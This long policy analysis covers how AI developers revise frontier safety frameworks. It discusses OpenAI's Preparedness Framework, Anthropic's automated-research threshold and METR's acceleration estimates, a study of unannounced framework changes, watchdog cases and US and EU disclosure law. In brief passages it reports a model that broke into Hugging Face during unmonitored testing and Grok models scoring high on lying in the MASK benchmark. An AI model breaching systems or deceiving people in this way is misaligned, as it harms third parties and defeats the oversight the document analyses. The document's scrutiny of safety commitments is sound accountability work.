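About ten weeks after OpenAI announced the revision, Help Net Security still cited the April 2025 framework when it explained what Critical meant for Terra. On that evidence, OpenAI designated two models as Critical under a document that it had expected to update before the first one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document on legal compliance, not the expected update, and in it OpenAI wrote that it would continue to use and evolve the Preparedness Framework.

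OpenAI has a good reason to revise the framework to cover training and testing. The 2025 text mainly applies to models the company is about to deploy, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

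OpenAI could also use a rewrite to drop the requirement to halt work. Readers could check for this by applying the old and new texts to the events of August 2026. If the new rule would have let OpenAI continue Astra work that the old one required it to stop, the new rule would be weaker in that respect, even if it required much better monitoring. OpenAI could make the comparison easy by listing the work it paused in August and marking what it would also have had to pause under the new rule.

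### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to apply because part of it concerns the company's rate of progress rather than the abilities of any one model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before.

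The second route has several conditions:

- Anthropic must observe the doubling or expect it.
- It compares the pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without AI's help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

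Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Models improved only about twice as fast. A threshold based on staff estimates would have produced a very different result.

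Anthropic has changed this threshold more than once. Its 2025 policy used a fixed period, early 2018 to early 2024, as the baseline for its highest research threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automated research among the changes since its previous report. Anthropic therefore changed the threshold in the same months that it was getting close to reaching it.

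The current wording corrects at least one weakness. In the spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The pace route covers that case. Counting expected progress also makes sense, because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend appears in test scores.

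Other parts of the wording make the threshold harder to meet or to check. A fixed period is the same for everyone, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so the company has to estimate it. The attribution condition is sensible, since faster progress from hiring more people is not a sign that AI is improving itself, but it also requires an estimate.

### METR's figure of 1.97

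In its August report, Anthropic judged that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", as Zinner quotes it. The company was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping up the pace since then. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products.

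METR had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97.

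Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would also have been true of 1.2, and readers could not tell the two apart. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The July estimate of 1.97 was 0.03 below the threshold of 2, a gap that means little when the measurement is so imprecise. For October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's index of general capability, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the July estimate was about as uncertain, the data could not show whether the true figure was above or below 2. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, 1.97 would hardly have counted as far enough below the threshold.

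Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The choice of baseline could explain why. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), gives METR's best guess that about 80% of the recent speed-up came from AI. Take the pace before the speed-up as 1 and the October pace as 1.9. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would have been

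1.9 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.18

The October pace was 1.9 times the old pace, but only 1.6 times the pace without AI (1.9 / 1.18). If AI's share of the speed-up stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI. Doubling the pace without AI is therefore a much higher bar than doubling the old pace. Anthropic could show which comparison it uses by publishing both ratios.

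METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 15 interviews and about 11 weeks of access to scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and other data. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, but was less sure how much AI had contributed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was not referring only to July.

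Readers can see METR's estimate of the pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, and acknowledged that withholding it made METR's work harder to check.

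For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing.

### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic announced its determination in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public. Zinner compared the three versions.

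| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the third version, Anthropic also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It is unclear from the dates alone how much METR influenced the decision. METR published its findings between the second and third filings, so they may have forced the decision, but Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold. Anthropic also knew METR's conclusions before the public did, because it had to decide what to redact.

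Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Someone who followed the safety policy but did not read stock market filings could easily have missed that Anthropic had met one of its most important thresholds.

### Why Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks, is dated the day before the third filing. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff.

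The two statements are compatible because the threshold can be met through the pace of progress across a series of models, including future ones. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, but its newest public model fits a pace of 17 points a year, its unreleased models fit a pace of 19, and it expects a pace of 22 next year. Anthropic could then truthfully report that the public model had not met the threshold but the company had.

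Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express. Mowshowitz writes that including the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so a system card for a released model is a poor guide to whether the company has met this threshold.

### What the determination cost, and how to check it

Anthropic's November test was strict in that it relied on expected progress, which leads to an earlier determination than waiting for results. It is less clear why Anthropic did not apply the same test in August. Zinner found nothing on the policy page more recent than the August report, so the words "observe or expect" were probably already in force. If Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97 in July and its models were still improving, expecting 2 would have required only a modest forecast. Anthropic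 could answer that it did not yet attribute enough of the speed-up to AI, but it would then need to explain what changed its mind by November.

Anthropic's determination that it had met the threshold counts against the suspicion that it reworded the threshold to avoid reaching it. But meeting the threshold had few consequences for Anthropic, because in February it had dropped its general promise to pause. Its plans for when the threshold is met include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and doing ambitious security research. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

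The November filing fits Anthropic's earlier argument that a company is more willing to declare that a threshold has been crossed when doing so has milder consequences. But it is only one case, and Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet test the forecast behind the determination. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR says redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. If the forecast is too sensitive to include, Anthropic could publish a hash of the file containing it now and the file itself a year later. Readers could then confirm that Anthropic had not altered the forecast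 and compare it with the progress that followed.

Judging the effect of the update would also require the February and August wordings of the threshold, and Anthropic's answer on whether the July figures crossed it under each. If the July figures would have crossed the threshold under the February wording, the update delayed the crossing by about four months.

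## How much threshold change goes undisclosed

Somebody noticed each of the AI policy changes described so far, so these cases cannot show how many changes go unnoticed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure this in a study published in September 2026. Zhu found that readers who relied only on a developer's own published account of what it changed would have missed or only partly understood about two-thirds of the changes that mattered.

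### What counts as a silent change

Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions: Anthropic had nine, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. That makes 19 revisions. The main analysis covers twelve of them, leaving out the five for which Anthropic published a redline, the Anthropic revision that withdrew the promise to define ASL-4, and one other.

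The unit of the study is a commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer commits itself to some practice, whether the wording is "we must" or only "we may consider". A commitment that lasts through several versions appears once for each revision, so the twelve revisions produced 710 entries. For each entry, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it, added it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations.

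A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence. Rewording a commitment without changing its strength does not count. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" counts, but dropping one introduced by "for example" does not.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

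- **Announced.** Meta wrote in its 2026 changelog that its response to a High model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence", so readers would not know that the discussions could become less frequent.
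- **Silent.** OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog covers this.

Two rates follow from these answers:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / material changes

lenient rate = silent / material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision had 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and left 10 silent, so

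strict rate = (10 + 14) / 42 = 57%

lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 24%

The strict rate suits readers who rely on the changelog alone, while the lenient rate suits those who would compare the two texts if the changelog hinted at a change.

### What Zhu found

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
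| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The 95% confidence interval is 59% to 69% for the overall strict rate and 26% to 35% for the lenient one. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 392 changes as independent. The changes come from only eight revisions, and whoever wrote a vague changelog entry about one commitment probably wrote vaguely about nearby commitments too.

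xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Zhu gives such revisions no rate at all. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. A developer can therefore stay out of the averages by explaining nothing.

For commitments about triggers and thresholds, the strict rate was 60% (47% to 71%), close to the average, and the lenient rate was 18%, the lowest of the nine categories in the study. Developers usually gave some sign that their thresholds had changed, but often left readers to work out how. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic dropped a rule that a fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power would trigger a full assessment. It announced the new schedule of Risk Reports without mentioning that it had removed the old trigger.

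Commitments about consequences had a strict rate of 53% (40% to 65%) and a lenient rate of 28%. One of the silent changes was to Anthropic's original promise to pause. Zhu found no mention in the company's account of version 2.0 that interim measures could now replace a pause.

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, while the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. This is very weak evidence about the law, because different companies revised their frameworks in each period. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so in both, and Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

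### Lists, prose and redlines

The strict rate was lower for changelogs with separate entries than for prose announcements (61% against 70%), as expected, since separate entries ought to reveal more. But the difference could easily be chance. Three of the eight revisions were announced in prose, and 13% of the 56 possible ways to choose three produce a gap at least as large.

Longer accounts did not reliably have lower rates. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind described version 3.1 in 358 words and had a rate of 48%. Zhu argues that the number of separate entries matters more, because developers that published more entries tended to have lower rates (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The evidence for this is also weak, because the correlation nearly vanished, at −0.13,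 when Zhu used the number of entries per material change instead. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six entries for revisions of similar size, but their rates were 86% and 48%.

Redlines did best, with a rate of zero, but this is almost true by definition because they mark every edit. To check this, Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The redline marked all five material changes. Someone who read only Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed one and got only a hint of another.

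The redline also marked six passages with purely editorial changes, and Anthropic did not indicate which edits mattered. Anthropic published nothing that states the direction of two of the five material changes. If Zhu had applied the strict test to the redline as written, those two would count as partially announced and the rate would be 40%. Similarly, Anthropic's insider exclusion of May 2025 counts as fully disclosed because a redline exists, although Anthropic called that revision minor.

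Comparing versions also requires access to the old text. Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements. Its changelog records changes to the threshold for automated AI research in June and July 2026. But by the time Zhu collected the files, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the document, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

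### Are weaker commitments harder to spot?

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, including xAI's. In 230 of them, or 75% (70% to 80%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out.

Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it weakened a commitment in one respect, even if it strengthened the commitment in another. Without the 54 mixed changes, the share of weakenings is 70%. Meta's change to its rule for High models is one of these mixed cases. Under the heading "Deploy with mitigations", Meta still promises not to release such a model externally without strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so the change is smaller than the two headings suggest.

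The 75% also leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With additions included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because both give every change the same weight. Dropping a promise to pause counts as much as moving a discussion from every six months to every twelve.

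The expert panel behind the AI Safety Index, which grades developers, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Zhu also found that, on the strict reading, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A gap this large would be unlikely if direction made no difference and the changes were independent (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

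| | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Developers failed to mention about a third of both the strengthenings and the weakenings. They made the direction clear for 68% of the strengthenings they did mention, but for only 45% of the weakenings. A typical unclear mention is Google DeepMind's announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, which told readers that something had changed but could easily be taken for an improvement. The lenient rate counts such mentions as disclosure, so it is about the same for both groups.

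The gap also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings and none of its 23 weakenings. If its two revisions are excluded, the strict figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to 6.

The study does offer suggestive evidence that developers are vaguer about weakenings than strengthenings, though the evidence is thin for companies other than Google DeepMind. In seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, weakenings went unmentioned more often than strengthenings. If direction made no difference, a result of at least seven of eight would occur only about 3.5% of the time. But several of these comparisons involve few changes or small differences. OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 the rates were 77% and 75%.

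### How reliable the coding is

Zhu wrote the coding rules, and a Claude model applied them in a first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries and spot-checked 45 of the others. The model repeated the whole task three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where at least one repeat run differed from the existing code. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

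α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers want at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions. The two other models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on its direction (0.92 for both). Their agreement scores on whether the developer had announced the change were below the 0.667 minimum, at 0.59 and 0.60.

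Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The models matched Zhu 94% of the time on the simpler question of whether a change was silent. Coders who follow the final rules can agree on the lenient rate, but a slightly different rule about what counts as a hint would change it a great deal. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% during the reviews, as Zhu moved dozens of changes from silent to partially announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

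All the outside coders were Claude models following one author's rules, so they may share misreadings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the developers in the study. Zhu has released the sample and its instructions so that others can code it. A few human coders could do this without much work, and they would be most useful for the announcement codes.

Some of the coding erred in developers' favor, which makes the strict rate too low. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy included deleting a model's weights among the possible responses to inadequate security. Anthropic removed that option, and Zhu counted the removal as announced because Anthropic had written that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Few readers would guess from that phrase that weight deletion had been removed.

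The rate of silent changes also depends on the unit counted. If a developer changes four commitments in one section and announces only one, three of the four changes are silent, but a count by section treats the whole section as announced. When Zhu grouped the changes into 170 sections in this way, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. Calling a section silent only if most of its changes were silent gave a strict rate of 58%. "Between half and two-thirds" is therefore a safer summary of the strict rate than 64%.

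The figure also can't yet be compared with other industries, and banks or airlines might describe their own policy changes just as badly. Social media would be a practical place to start. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Transparency Hub is now open source* (2026) describes an archive of policy documents from more than 300 social media companies, with software that detects and downloads new versions. To calculate a rate, researchers would still have to find each company's own account of its changes and compare it with the archived documents.

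### Why silence does not prove concealment

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, the unintended loss of information that Vaughan described at NASA. The people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind, such as "less prescriptive safeguards", and overlook individual commitments that changed. This would explain why a third of all changes were only partly announced.

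The other explanation is decoupling, which Zhu takes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson. An organisation decouples when the formal structure it shows outsiders comes to differ from what it does. For instance, a developer might publicise a new safety report but say little about the safeguards it has loosened. Decoupling predicts that unflattering changes will be harder to see, whereas structural secrecy predicts patchy disclosure of both weakenings and strengthenings. Zhu therefore argues that the gap between the two fits decoupling better.

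The gap in the data is too small and inconsistent to support that argument, and structural secrecy could also produce a gap. A new safeguard usually has a name and a team that wants credit for it, while a weakening may be a by-product of shortening the text. Google DeepMind once listed the evidence it would use to monitor models after release, including attempted misuse and further tests. It later replaced the list with the words "post-market monitoring", a change an editor could easily see as tidying up.

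The importance of the undisclosed changes would be a better test of whether companies are hiding them or are merely careless. A company that wanted to hide bad news would hide the worst of it, while a careless one would mostly leave out details. The examples are mixed. Anthropic disclosed that it was loosening its unilateral commitments in 2026, and Meta listed its new response to High models, but Anthropic did not disclose an important 2024 change to its promise to pause. Scoring all 392 changes for importance, without knowing which ones the developers had announced, would give a clearer answer.

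A change can be silent in this sense without being secret, since the new text is public and anyone with both versions can find the change. Zhu counts only the company's own publications as its account of a change, so a change is still silent if an employee explained it at length on a personal blog. Proof of concealment would have to come from inside the company, such as a draft changelog that shows someone deleted an entry.

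### What other checks catch

A framework that was vague from the start, or that its developer has never revised, contains no silent changes. Five of the twelve developers had published only one labelled version. Stelling and colleagues can assess such frameworks because they score what a framework contains. They marked each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A commitment worded "we may consider" scored lower than one worded "we will". Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

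This approach reveals gaps that comparing versions would miss. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. But Stelling and colleagues score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a developer could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

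These scores go out of date when a developer revises its framework. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which it has since replaced. Microsoft scored 90% for describing how it governs its framework, partly because it promised a review every six months. It later changed this to at least every twelve months.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. The researchers compared the versions but listed only changes that lowered a score. For Google DeepMind's version 3.0, they described five groups of weaker or vaguer wording. Zhu found 17 changes in the same revision that weakened the framework and 7 that strengthened it.

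Neither study would detect a company that leaves its policy's wording unchanged but doesn't follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, looks for such breaches as well as for policy changes, and publishes both on a web page called the AI Policy Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes some of its cases, including one about xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing the limit in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, so the limit, which xAI removed in June 2026, had come close to blocking at least one release.

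The Watchtower also covers pages outside the safety frameworks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that The Midas Project noticed Anthropic had removed several voluntary commitments it made with the Biden administration in 2023, including a promise to share information about managing AI risks. Anthropic appears to have given no notice. Zhu would not have counted this change, because the commitments were on the company's transparency hub, not in its framework.

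Some breaches are disputed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for hacking, without safeguards against misalignment that critics thought the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. Gallagher classifies the case as "evading the rules" and points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

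The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, which gives it a reason to look hardest for failures. Its examples are useful leads, and readers can check many of them against public documents. But according to Zhu, the Watchtower has no fixed definition of a material change and no test of whether two people would log the same edits. It also has no count of all the edits and releases its staff examined, so readers can't use it to work out how common unannounced changes are.

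## What the law requires and what a full public record would contain

California, New York and the European Union have all written rules on how AI developers must report changes to their safety frameworks. The rules all require developers to give a reason for a change, but none clearly requires a complete list of what changed. Zhu found that developers' own accounts left out or only hinted at about two-thirds of material changes.

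### California, New York and the European Union

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires such a company to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

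The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification". The act requires a state department to review three other definitions every year, but not this phrase. The phrase also applies to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu judges each commitment separately. A developer could therefore argue that rewriting one footnote does not materially modify a long policy, even if the footnote determines which employees count as a threat, as Anthropic's did in May 2025.

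Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A changelog that called a looser trigger a "clarification" might break this rule, but the Attorney General would have to notice the change before suing.

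New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the amended version, signed in March 2026, copies many of California's definitions, including the revenue test. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, the act requires material changes to be posted with an explanation within 30 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

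A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act and can write rules on further reporting or publication. It could define what counts as a material change, or require a full list of changes, without a new law. Cooley notes that California did not give its agency similar power.

The EU's rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose whether to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Code is not legally binding, but developers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

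For every update, material or not, a signatory must write a changelog "describing how and why" the framework changed, with a version number and date. It must give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, within five business days of approving the update. But it has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

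| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above the computing and revenue limits | Developers above the same limits | Developers of models with "systemic risk" that sign |
| Which changes count | "Material" ones, undefined | Material ones | Every update |
| What the developer owes | New framework and a justification | New framework and an explanation | Changelog of how and why |
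| Who sees it, and when | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days; the public may get a summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the EU would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, and a missing changelog entry would not prove that by itself.

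### Changes that the rules miss

A developer in California can use a looser trigger before the public learns about it, because SB 53 sets no waiting period between a change and a release. The developer must still publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessment and the results. That report might mention the new trigger, but SB 53 does not require a comparison with the old one.

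The EU Code requires a signatory to approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. This deadline is in the section on creating a framework. The section on updates has no equivalent, so a signatory could apparently approve a looser trigger the day before a launch and inform the AI Office the following week.

The duty to explain a change also applies only when the text changes. A developer that grants itself an exception or reinterprets an existing sentence has not modified the text, so it owes no justification. For example, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because they interpreted the same wording differently. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

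The EU Code goes further here. At least once a year, signatories must review any cases in which they did not follow their framework, and the reasons. They must also keep a record of key risk decisions that they can show the AI Office on request. This record might show when a company first thought a model had reached a threshold, which outsiders could not establish for OpenAI's Astra.

Lawmakers in California and New York both dropped requirements for third-party audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's original act required an annual independent audit and a published, redacted report, but the March amendments removed these requirements. Senator Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026, *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026), that would add third-party verification to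 New York's law.

xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 would be a natural first case for California. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it, including the removal of the limit on lying, and found no published account of any of them. If SB 53 covers xAI and any of the changes was material in the legal sense, xAI owed the public a justification by 30 July. Zhu may have missed a statement, and the legal meaning of "material" could be narrower than the study's. The Attorney General could resolve both points by asking xAI for its justification.

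### Why a reason is not a list

The changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework shows that a developer can give a reason for changing a threshold without saying what changed. In the entry for 8 June 2026, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for automated research "to better reflect the underlying threat model and clarify how the threshold is operationalized". Without the earlier version, which Anthropic had withdrawn, readers cannot tell whether a model would now reach the threshold sooner or later.

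One vague line can arguably satisfy even the EU's stricter-sounding requirement to explain "how and why." Microsoft's entry on "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" gives a change and a reason for it, but not whether updates became more or less frequent.

An enumeration lists each material change with its direction. Google DeepMind's announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds would need three lines for the research threshold alone:

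| Old wording | New wording | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Can or has been used" to speed up AI development | "Has been used" | Looser, because potential use no longer counts |
| "(e.g. 2x)" | No figure | Unclear |
| "2020-2024 rates" | "historical rates" | Unclear until Google DeepMind names the years |

Writing "unclear" in the last column is useful because readers then know what to ask the company. Smaller changes are even easier to list. In one of Zhu's examples, a developer first promised that red-teaming "will" update a safety case (its argument that a model is safe), then wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". In another, an "appropriate governance function" replaced three named councils. A company could announce both changes as clearer governance without mentioning that someone had lost a duty.

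Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline doesn't quite meet this requirement because it doesn't show direction, though Zhu says it does so automatically. Zhu also warns that developers could comply in form only, by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. A workable rule would require both a redline and a list of material changes.

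The rule would also have to define "material", or a developer could omit a change by deciding it was minor. Lawmakers could use the test Zhu applied to each commitment.

Listing every material change to a policy would not be much work. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained 86, and at 30 words each, the list would run to about 2,600 words, less than a fifth of the length of the account Anthropic published. The people who draft a revision already have the old and new texts.

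Readers need a list of changes before they can judge whether the reasons justify them. Developers would still need to give those reasons, because a list alone cannot show whether a change was sensible.

### Clinical trials: dated plans that journals did not enforce

Medical researchers have kept a public record of this sort for years. Before a trial begins, they register the outcomes they plan to measure, such as deaths within a year. Registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep a dated copy of every version of the registration. The aim is to stop researchers from measuring many things and reporting whichever turned out well. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test five independent, unplanned outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

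Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether leading journals held researchers to their plans. For all 67 trials that five major medical journals published over six weeks, they compared the outcomes in the paper with those in the protocol or registry entry. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that lets researchers change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. When the team found undisclosed changes, it sent the journal a correction letter and put its working online. It then tracked what happened to the letters for a year.

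Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the main results by which a trial is judged, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring the additions.

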